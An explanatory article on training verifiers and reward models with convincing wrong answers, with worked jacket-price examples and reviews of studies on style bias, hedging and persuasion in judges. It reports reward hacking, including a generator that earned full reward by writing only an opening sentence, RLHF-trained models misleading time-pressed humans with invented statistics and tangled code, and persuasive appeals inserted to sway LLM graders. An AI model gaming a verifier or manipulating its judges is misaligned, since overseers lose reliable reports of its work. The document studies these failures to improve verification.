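# Training verifiers on persuasive errors, and what the verifiers learn from them

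## What is a verifier, and why train it on mistakes that look right?

A verifier is a machine-learning model trained to judge whether an answer, or one step of an answer, is correct. The answers usually come from a second model, the generator, which is a large language model that writes out its reasoning on a maths problem, a program or a factual question and then gives a result. Generators make mistakes, and outside textbooks there is often no answer key, so developers train verifiers to check the answers. They have some reason to expect this to work, because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended problems in frontier mathematics, three models checked the steps of their own solutions, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

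For example, a problem might ask for the final price of an $80 jacket after a shop cuts the price by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. The cut takes off $20, leaving $60, and the rise adds a quarter of $60, or $15, so the final price is $75. A tempting wrong answer is $80, because a 25% cut and a 25% rise seem to cancel. A good verifier gives $75 a high score and $80 a low one.

### Uses, kinds and losses

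The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-n selection. The generator writes n answers to a question, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built an early system of this kind for grade-school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final number alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem. With the verifier choosing its answers, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter one that answered on its own.

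Verifiers also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the generator tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys both uses and a third, filtering model-written solutions before developers train on them. A verifier can also help a person directly by flagging the line of a long proof or program that is worth rechecking.

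A verifier that outputs a number is called a reward model. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer. Its labels are easy to produce when the final result is easy to check, but a solution that reaches $75 through two offsetting errors gets the same score as a sound one. A process reward model scores each step, so it can identify "the two changes cancel" as the faulty step. Step labels take more work to produce. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. Their model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. A critic writes out the problems it finds, for instance that the rise applies to $60 and not to $80. Some critics also give a score.

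Training adjusts the verifier's parameters to shrink a loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the labels. With the classification loss (cross-entropy), the verifier outputs a probability r that the answer is right, and the loss is −log r for a right answer and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one. The Bradley-Terry loss works on pairs. It takes a right and a wrong answer to the same question and equals

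−log σ(r(right) − r(wrong)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r can be any number, and only the gap between the two scores counts; adding 10 to both changes nothing.

Suppose a half-trained verifier scores the $75 answer at 1 and the $80 answer at 2. The gap is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss (in natural logarithms) is 1.31. Suppose it also scores an obviously wrong solution, which prices the jacket at $8,000, at −4. Paired with the same $75 answer, that solution gives a gap of 5 and a loss of 0.007. Training pushes the two scores in a pair apart in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.73 for the $80 answer and 0.007 for the $8,000 answer, so the convincing mistake moves the verifier about a hundred times as much as the obvious one.

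### The trouble with ordinary mistakes

Many of the mistakes that a developer gets by sampling from a weak generator are of the $8,000 kind. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's work. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models would miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the result read like a sound solution. A verifier trained mainly on the weak models' mistakes can do well just by spotting sloppiness. Cobbe and colleagues found that their own verifiers remained effective even when they were much smaller than the generator, and took this as a hint that the verifiers relied on coarse heuristics. Strong generators produce convincing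 mistakes, but they make fewer mistakes altogether, so collecting them takes more sampling.

A verifier with a low error rate on ordinary samples can still do badly where people need it most. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for the simple case of a yes-or-no verifier. If the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share α of wrong answers and rejects a share β of right ones, then an accepted answer is right with probability

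p(1 − β) / [(1 − p)α + p(1 − β)].

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers (α) and rejects 10% of right ones (β). On questions that the generator gets right half the time, about 95% of the answers the verifier accepts are right. On questions that the generator gets right one time in fifty, only about 27% are.

Graded scores add a further difficulty because best-of-n selection returns only the highest-scoring answer. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive the exact distribution of that answer's rank. If ranks run from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer the generator might give to 1 for the highest, the selected answer's rank u has density n·u^(n−1). The chance that it falls in the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^n, or nearly one half at n = 64. Scoring errors confined to that top 1% barely change the verifier's average accuracy, but they can spoil nearly half of the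 answers the system returns. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) derives a trade-off in which increasing n makes a good candidate more likely but also draws more candidates from the tail, where the scores are less reliable.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter system improved as n rose to 400 and then got worse, which they attributed to search finding solutions that fool the verifier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted curves to the same effect for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The effect isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a verifier that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selection doesn't suffer. The harm depends on whether the errors line up with what selection favours. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five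 tasks, with up to 32 candidates per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average. This failure therefore looks rare at modest n, at least for those models and tasks.

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure for longer and also changes the generator. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study accepted errors, which are wrong answers that pass the verifier and so earn reward. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of answers early in training and 60% later, while the wrong share of accepted answers grows from 10% to 30%. Average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but the rate of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer, no monitor using only the training record can distinguish a run with accepted errors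 from a run without them. Detecting these errors therefore requires correctness labels from another source.

This supports using those labels on mistakes that a verifier would otherwise accept. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) adds to the case by reporting that a better evaluator choosing among fewer candidates can outperform a weaker one choosing among more. Enrichment means raising the share of convincing mistakes in the training data above their natural rate. Developers select such mistakes from a generator's output, pay people to write them, or train a model to produce them.

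### Persuasive to whom?

A persuasive error is a wrong answer or step that a given judge, human or model, tends to accept as right. An error that persuades one judge may not persuade another. When Lightman and colleagues chose which solutions to send to their labellers, they looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", meaning solutions that their best current process reward model rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer. Such a solution is informative because the model must have misjudged at least one of its steps. It stops being persuasive to the model once the model has learned to catch the error.

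Some errors are hard for both people and models to catch, however. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write wrong solutions that a small verifier would score highly, and they call this score "convincingness". The wrong solutions that were harder for the small verifier to catch were also harder for people to catch under time pressure. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared several kinds of flaw, including contradictions and invented facts, and found that a missing premise was the hardest for both human readers and model verifiers to notice. The jacket error is close to this type, because the solution never mentions that the two percentages apply to different prices and the reader has to work that out.

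How persuasive an error is and how hard the question is are separate things, though they are easy to confuse. A rambling, self-contradictory attempt at an olympiad problem is unpersuasive, while the wrong answer to the jacket question, which is meant for schoolchildren, is persuasive. Zhou and colleagues sorted their problems by how many models could solve them. On harder problems, the verifiers rejected more right answers, often because they compared them with their own wrong solutions. Their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent relation to difficulty and depended much more on which model had written the answer.

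A persuasive error is different from a confident one. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's written justification helps a judge decide whether its answer is right, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They reworded justifications to sound uncertain, starting with the answers the model was least sure of. This typically raised the score by less than 0.02, and hedging everything worked about as well as hedging selectively. The judges were three language models, which in a small study had agreed moderately well with 19 students. If a confident tone had been the main thing misleading the judges, removing it should have helped more. Tone may still matter to other verifiers, and training can make a verifier sensitive to it.

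### One jacket, four answers

We can use the jacket problem to separate an answer's errors from how the answer sounds. The same writer wrote all four answers below.

| Version | Text of the answer |
|---|---|
| Right, assured | The cut takes $20 off $80 and leaves $60. The rise adds 25% of $60, which is $15. The jacket costs $75. |
| Right, hesitant | I think the cut takes $20 off, so maybe $60 is left. The rise might then be 25% of that, around $15. Perhaps $75? |
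| Wrong, assured | The price falls by 25% and then rises by 25%. The changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The jacket costs $80. |
| Wrong, hesitant | I think the price falls by 25% and then rises by 25%. Those might cancel, if I have this right. Perhaps $80? |

Suppose a developer adds many answers like the confident $80 one to the training data, all labelled wrong. Training then lowers that answer's score. But the labels don't include the reason an answer is wrong, so the verifier can reduce the loss by using any feature that distinguishes these answers from the right ones in the data. It could learn at least four different things.

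The developer hopes the verifier learns flaw detection, where it lowers the score because of the mistake itself, whatever the answer's style. Only the two $80 answers then lose points. If it learns style distrust, it lowers the score because an answer is fluent, polished or confident, so only the two assured answers lose points. This can seriously harm best-of-n selection, where a hesitant, wrong answer of $80 may now beat an assured, correct answer of $75.

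A verifier that becomes more suspicious in general gives every answer a lower score. If all four scores drop by the same amount, their order doesn't change, and best-of-n selection returns the same jacket price as before. The added suspicion does harm when the verifier has to accept or reject each answer, because more correct answers now score below the threshold.

The last candidate is a tell, a feature that reveals which source wrote an answer and so predicts its label without any checking. For example, one model might have written all the added mistakes and always ended with a line beginning "Final price:". None of the four answers above has that line, so a verifier that learned this tell would pass the $80 answers as easily as it did before training. Adding the line to any of the four, including a correct $75 answer, would lower its score.

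| Version | Flaw detection | Style distrust | General suspicion | Tell ("Final price:") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, assured | keeps its score | falls | falls | falls only with the line |
| Right, hesitant | keeps its score | keeps its score | falls | falls only with the line |
| Wrong, assured | falls | falls | falls | falls only with the line |
| Wrong, hesitant | falls | keeps its score | falls | falls only with the line |

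A verifier will score the assured $80 lower after training whether it has learned flaw detection, style distrust or general suspicion. If it has learned the tell, it will do the same when the answer comes from the model that wrote the training mistakes. A developer who tests the verifier only on fresh errors of the kind it trained on will therefore see an improvement in every case. To distinguish the explanations, the developer also has to test the other three answers, and has to use a different writer to detect the tell. A verifier can also learn a mixture, so one that has learned mostly flaw detection and a little style distrust might take 3 points off the assured $80, 2 off the hesitant $80 and 1 off the assured $75.

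## Do ordinary verifiers and human judges trust fluent, confident answers?

What a verifier learns from enrichment depends partly on how it already treats polished answers. Training on polished mistakes might cancel an existing bias toward polish, but it could create a bias against polish in a verifier that had none. Verifiers trained on mathematical correctness mostly ignore rewording, though they also miss many errors. Reward models trained on people's preferences favour stated confidence, and people without an answer key are less likely to notice mistakes in an assertive answer.

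### Rewording a solution and breaking it

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two open families of process reward models for mathematics, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. After each step, a Skywork model estimates how likely the solution is to succeed, and its final estimate is the solution's score. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

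The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where the errors are. Some edits changed only the wording, the length or the order of phrases within a step, and GPT-4o checked that the mathematics had stayed the same. Other edits broke the solution or its link to the question. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change for the 7-billion-parameter version of each verifier.

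| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Style had little effect on either verifier's scores. Qwen's score dropped by nearly a full point for some solutions broken by an inserted assumption and hardly moved for others, while Skywork's usually fell only a little. The paper contradicts itself on solutions paired with another question, so its results there are weak evidence for comparing the two verifiers. According to its text, Skywork penalised the mismatch and Qwen missed it, but in the averages above, Qwen's score changed more.

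Some of the apparent misses may also be fair scores. In one example, GPT-4o added "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step, and the solution then continued as before. If the final answer is still right, a verifier that predicts success has some reason not to change the score.

### Training a generator on the verifier's scores

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition with 30 problems a year, using only a verifier's scores as reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as verifier, average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%, or roughly one problem in 30.

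With the Qwen verifier, reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so the verifier had no wrong step to penalize.

To measure how much of the Skywork reward came from wording, the team collected the trained generator's answers to the 2025 AIME and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The untrained generator earned an average of 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording cut the trained generator's reward to 0.472. So 0.169 of the gain, or 43%, disappeared when the wording changed. (The team also used an automated search to find text that raises the scores of flawed solutions, which worked well on the smallest verifier and much less well on the two larger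 ones.)

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Rewording ordinary solutions changed scores by about 0.02, which is less than it should have if the models were fluency detectors. Wording mattered only in answers that training had already optimized for the verifier's score. Reinforcement learning can find unusual phrasings that raise a score even if the verifier doesn't generally score fluent prose higher.

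The rewording test also used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, while training used the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Tiwari and colleagues don't report the same rewording test on the untrained generator's answers, so part of the 0.169 could come from the smaller verifier reacting more to any rewording.

The other 57% of the gain is more worrying because it survived rewording even though almost none of the answers were right. The verifier was giving high scores to bad mathematics however the generator phrased it. Some of this could still be an effect of style, since a reworded answer may keep its layout and number of steps, but it could equally be a failure to notice errors. The empty answers satisfied the Qwen verifier because its score measures the absence of mistakes and ignores progress, not because they were fluent. A rule requiring a final answer would have blocked them.

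The generator was also so small that it could hardly solve AIME problems, so it had little chance to earn reward by being right. A stronger generator might have gained reward and accuracy together, at least for a while. The experiment shows that these verifiers are unsafe as the only source of reward for a weak generator on hard problems. Showing that they prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one would take a different experiment, with a benchmark that varies style and correctness separately.

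### Scoring a solution without its question

Verifiers may be responding mainly to a solution's internal consistency rather than its style. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by hiding parts of the input before the verifier chose among several solutions. Their main generator averaged 64.4% on four maths benchmarks when it gave a single answer. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier chose among 16 answers, the average rose to 66.5%. It was still 66.1% when the verifier couldn't see the question. Hiding the second half of each solution lowered the average to 64.6%, removing nearly all of the gain.

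Another verifier, an outcome reward model built on Llama 3.1, relied more on the question. It chose among eight answers from a much weaker generator, which raised the generator's average from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question and to 32.2% without it. With the wrong question, the average was 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection.

Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that reward models assess coherence more than whether the reasoning solves the problem. But part of the effect could arise because a written solution usually repeats the facts it needs. The correct jacket answer states the $80 price, the 25% cut and the 25% rise, so a verifier can check the arithmetic without the question. It would need the question only to notice, for example, that the customer had asked for the price before the rise. Scores also moved more when Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in the question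 than when they removed it, so the verifier was evidently comparing the question and solution when it had both.

Hiding the question affected scores more than it affected selection. In Tiwari and colleagues' test, it lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by 0.20 on average. But in Xu and colleagues' test, it lowered the result of choosing among 16 answers only from 67.4% to 67.2%. Both can be true if the scores of all the answers to a question fall by about the same amount.

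A verifier that relies on coherence will do badly against the consistent mistakes that Zhou and colleagues saw in strong generators' answers, because such answers pass a coherence check whatever their tone.

### Stated confidence and hedging

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence alone sways reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer. They made two copies of a response and appended a high confidence score, from 7 to 10, to one copy and a low score, from 0 to 3, to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, for both the better and the worse responses in the benchmark. When the worse response carried the high score and the better response the low one, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

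Leng and colleagues also trained a reward model further on pairs that labelled high confidence as better on good responses and worse on bad ones. The retrained model then favoured the low confidence number on the worse responses. So a modest amount of targeted data can reverse this bias where it does harm. A number at the end of a response is an unusually obvious signal, though, and a confident sentence might have a different effect.

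In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions and produced versions with confident phrases, such as "I am confident that", and versions with hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges also saw a reference answer, so they could check each answer directly. The table gives the share of answers that three of the five judges called correct, for answers originally written by GPT-4.

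| Judge | Answers | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | right | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | wrong | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | right | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | wrong | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B were slightly less likely to accept an answer when it was worded confidently, and much less likely when it was hedged. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers when they were hedged, even though it had the reference answer. GPT-4-turbo was slightly more likely to accept hedged answers, both right and wrong. Some of the penalty for hedging may be reasonable, because a few of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", come close to declining to answer, though a drop of 47 points is harder to justify.

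The penalty for hedging can lead a judge to choose a wrong response over a right one. In a second task, the judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. Llama-3-8B chose the right one 77.0% of the time when both were plainly worded, but only 46.8% of the time when the right one hedged and the wrong one didn't. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much less, from 93.3% to 88.3%.

These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that hedging barely affected how well judges separated right answers from wrong ones, because a uniform penalty leaves the ranking intact. The penalty distorts the ranking when only some answers hedge and the hedging has little to do with which ones are right. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanation sounds and how certain the model is internally, so tone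 is a poor guide even to the model's own certainty.

### Appeals to the judge

A writer can also try to persuade a judge openly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write maths solutions with deliberate errors, then added a persuasive sentence to each. They used seven kinds of appeal, including flattery, pity, a claim that an expert had validated the solution, and a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Fourteen language models scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

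The appeal to past approval, called "consistency", had the strongest effect. It raised GPT-3.5's average score on one set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8%. Most increases were much smaller. Combining two appeals raised scores more, by up to 10.6% for one judge. Telling that judge to ignore persuasion only partly reduced the effect, and asking it to explain its reasoning tended to increase the effect, because the persuasive sentence ended up in the explanation.

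Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable to persuasive appeals, but their results for GPT-4o are more mixed. Across seven crude appeals and six sets of problems, adding the appeal lowered the score GPT-4o gave in 28 of 42 cases. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six sets, by as much as 6.5%. The paper's averages for the strength of each appeal count only the cases where the score rose, so they overstate what a writer could expect to gain from using one.

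Without any appeal, the four judges for which the paper gives detailed results awarded the wrong solutions between 2.6 and 4.4 points out of 5. Partial credit may explain some of this, since many of the solutions contained a single slip in otherwise sound work. Even so, the appeals changed scores by a few tenths of a point at most, while the errors that judges missed or forgave were worth several points. The study used only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether the same appeals would have raised the scores of correct ones equally.

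Nearly all the judges in these studies of confidence and persuasion are models from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant, however. Lee and colleagues found that larger judges were less affected by hedges, but Hwang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was swayed by persuasion more often than the version with 8 billion.

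### Human judges

People produce many of the labels that verifiers learn from, so their tendency to trust confident writing can end up in the training data. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of assertive responses, 4.3% of ordinary ones and 7.1% of cautious ones, while the researchers reported them in 24.6%, 20.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

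The crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers in ordinary text, less than a tenth as many in assertive text, and more than half as many in cautious text. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Complicated language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

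Assertiveness also correlated with higher ratings overall (0.68), while factual errors lowered a response's rating far less than a refusal to answer did. A reward model trained on such ratings is likely to learn to favour confidence. This probably helps to explain why Leng and colleagues' reward models did so while the mathematical verifiers in Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test barely reacted to style. Those verifiers are meant to predict success or find wrong steps, and an assertive tone doesn't make a solution more likely to succeed or its steps more likely to be right.

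Tone doesn't always sway people's judgments. Lee and colleagues had nine people judge the same kind of factual answers as their language-model judges. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. These people had a reference answer to compare with, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to look the facts up. The study is small, but it suggests that people rely on tone mostly when checking is hard.

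*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied human judges who would find checking very hard. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or ten minutes to judge a program. The generator was trained with RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally uses scores from a reward model that imitates human judgements. Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after RLHF on questions that the generator got wrong both times. For the passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, where the reward came from passing two simple tests, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The generator had barely improved at either task.

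The trained generator defended its wrong answers about the passages with invented statistics and arguments that were no longer self-contradictory. Its wrong programs became more convincing because they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. People gave up following the code and relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. A verifier that had learned to treat polish as a sign of error wouldn't catch these programs.

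Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF caused the change. A second team found in the published code that the generator received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training, usually too little to answer the question, and that the reward models received none of the passage. The generator therefore usually had to guess, and the reward could depend only on how the argument sounded. When the second team gave both models the whole passage and switched to a generator that could handle long texts and reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with its reward. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. The fault was milder in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. The original team replied that cutting texts is common in practice and that a reward model without the passage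 represents a person who has no time to read it.

Despite this criticism, the human results still show that people under time pressure accept many more wrong answers when training has rewarded arguments for sounding right. They provide little evidence of how often a well-built training process would produce such arguments. The faulty set-up also shows a risk in training verifiers, because a verifier that can't see the evidence that makes an answer wrong has little to learn from except how the answer sounds.

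Factors other than tone also affect persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and elite competitive debaters argue for British policy positions in text conversations. The AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and began in under a second. After the debaters had practised against the AI for two sessions, its lead was still 4.1 points. The lead vanished when the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. This suggests that the quantity of information can itself persuade, so a developer who compares confident with hesitant answers should keep their length the same. The experiment measured opinions on policy, which have no answer key, so it doesn't show whether people can spot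 a mistake.

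## Does the training objective reward finding the flaw or reading the style?

A verifier reaches the lowest loss by finding every flaw. It can also lower the loss by reading style if the right and wrong answers in the training data differ in style. The effect of adding persuasive errors therefore depends as much on the right answers in the data as on the errors.

### Counting the answers

Suppose a generator writes 50 right answers, 40 of them in a confident style, and 50 wrong answers, 20 of them in a confident style. In this natural set, 40 of the 60 confident answers are right (67%), but only 10 of the 40 hesitant ones are (25%). A verifier that could judge only by style would therefore do best by favouring confident answers.

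A developer then builds an enriched set of 80 wrong answers, all assured, and 20 right answers in the natural mix, 16 assured and 4 hesitant. In this set, only 17% of the assured answers are right, and all 4 hesitant answers are right. The table compares these two sets with three variations.

| Training set | Right answers (assured + hesitant) | Wrong answers (assured + hesitant) | Share of assured answers that are right | Share of hesitant answers that are right |
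|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 40 + 10 | 20 + 30 | 67% | 25% |
| Enriched | 16 + 4 | 80 + 0 | 17% | 100% |
| Enriched, equal numbers | 40 + 10 | 50 + 0 | 44% | 100% |
| Enriched, every answer assured | 20 + 0 | 80 + 0 | 20% | no such answers |
| Natural plus 100 assured errors | 40 + 10 | 120 + 30 | 25% | 25% |

Hesitation still predicts correctness when right and wrong answers are equally common, so the higher overall error rate doesn't cause the reversal, though it may separately make a verifier more suspicious of every answer. When every answer sounds confident, style doesn't predict correctness. But the verifier then sees no hesitant answers, so this training may do little to correct a bias it already has against them.

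Style is also uninformative in the last set, because 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones are assured. The developer had to add 100 errors to make those shares equal. With fewer added, assured answers would still be more likely to be right than hesitant ones, though by a smaller margin than before enrichment, while adding more than 100 would reverse the advantage. The same kind of error can therefore reduce a bias toward polish or create one against it, depending on how many the developer adds and what the right answers look like.

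On the enriched set, a verifier that gives every answer a 20% chance of being right has an average classification loss of 0.50. Taking style into account lowers the loss to 0.43, while finding every flaw lowers it to nearly zero, so the objective rewards finding flaws much more than reading style. But training improves a verifier in small steps, and the early steps rely on features it can already detect. If it learns only to use style, it will score hesitant natural answers (25% right) above assured ones (67% right).

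Replacing obvious mistakes with persuasive ones may therefore stop a verifier from relying on sloppiness, only to give it another superficial cue.

### Comparing answers in pairs

With the Bradley-Terry loss, every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, so the overall rate of errors no longer matters. Style still does. To see how, suppose that a verifier's score depends on just two features:

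r = a·f + b·s

Here f is 1 for an answer without flaws and 0 for a flawed one, and s is 1 for an assured answer and 0 for a hesitant one. Training adjusts the weights a and b. A verifier with a large a and a b of zero scores answers only on whether they have flaws, while one with a negative b lowers an answer's score for sounding assured. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), statisticians have used Bradley-Terry models with linear scores of this kind since 1973.

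The gap between the two scores in a pair is

gap = a·[f(right) − f(wrong)] + b·[s(right) − s(wrong)].

The loss is −log σ(gap), and its derivative with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)). Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so by the chain rule one pair changes the weights in proportion to

- for a: (1 − σ(gap))·[f(right) − f(wrong)]
- for b: (1 − σ(gap))·[s(right) − s(wrong)]

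The factor 1 − σ(gap) gives convincing mistakes extra weight, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a form of implicit hard-example mining. The factor is always positive, so the direction b moves depends only on which answer is more assured.

Suppose a verifier starts with a = 1 and b = 1, so it values assurance as much as correctness.

| Pair | s(right) − s(wrong) | Gap | Push on a | Push on b |
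|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: assured $75, hesitant $80 | 1 | 2 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Matched: assured $75, assured $80 | 0 | 1 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Wrong answer more assured: hesitant $75, assured $80 | −1 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The ordinary pair strengthens the verifier's preference for assured answers, b. The matched pair doesn't change b, because its two answers have the same style and the verifier can't use style to tell them apart. Only a pair whose wrong answer is the more assured lowers b. At first this removes an unwarranted preference for assurance, but if b falls below zero, the verifier starts to penalize answers for sounding assured.

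When right and wrong answers in the natural set are paired at random, the right answer is more assured in 48% of pairs, the wrong answer is more assured in 8%, and both have the same style in 44%. In the enriched set, the wrong answer is more assured in 20% of pairs and both have the same style in the other 80%. The right answer is never more assured, so no pairs push b back up. If the developer also makes every right answer assured, the two answers in every pair have the same style and b doesn't change.

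A strong enough style preference can outweigh correctness. If b is −2 and a is 1, the assured $75 answer scores −1 and the hesitant $80 answer scores 0. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues more generally that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic preference for features such as familiar formats or concision, and that this preference reverses the ranking of any pair where it outweighs the difference in merit. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the same problem in reward models trained on human preferences, which can reduce their loss by favouring long, agreeable or flattering responses.

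Switching to the classification loss probably wouldn't avoid the problem. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers on comparisons, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In preliminary experiments, they found the two losses interchangeable for the overall course of training.

If the verifier can see every flaw, as assumed so far, a rises on every pair while b moves only on some, so flaw detection should come to dominate. But the verifier misjudges persuasive errors. Suppose it reads f as 1 for the right answer and 0.9 for a persuasive wrong one. With the hesitant $75 and the assured $80, the gap is then −0.9, the push on a is only 0.07 and the push on b is −0.71. The more persuasive the error, the larger the share of the correction that goes to style. If the two answers match in style, the push on a is still small (about 0.05), but b doesn't move.

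Training can also change how a neural network computes f, so that the network identifies the flawed answer as flawed. Whether enrichment works depends largely on whether training does this or only changes b.

### Why a network may take the easier cue

Researchers have studied this choice mostly in image classifiers and small artificial problems. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the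 objects changed places.

Location and shape fit the training pictures equally well, so nothing in the data favoured shape. An enriched set can have the same defect. If every right answer is worded hesitantly and every wrong one confidently, a verifier that uses only style can reach the same loss as one that finds every flaw.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken them, for example from a metal marker on the scan, and using that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. A verifier that relies on a tell would make the same kind of mistake.

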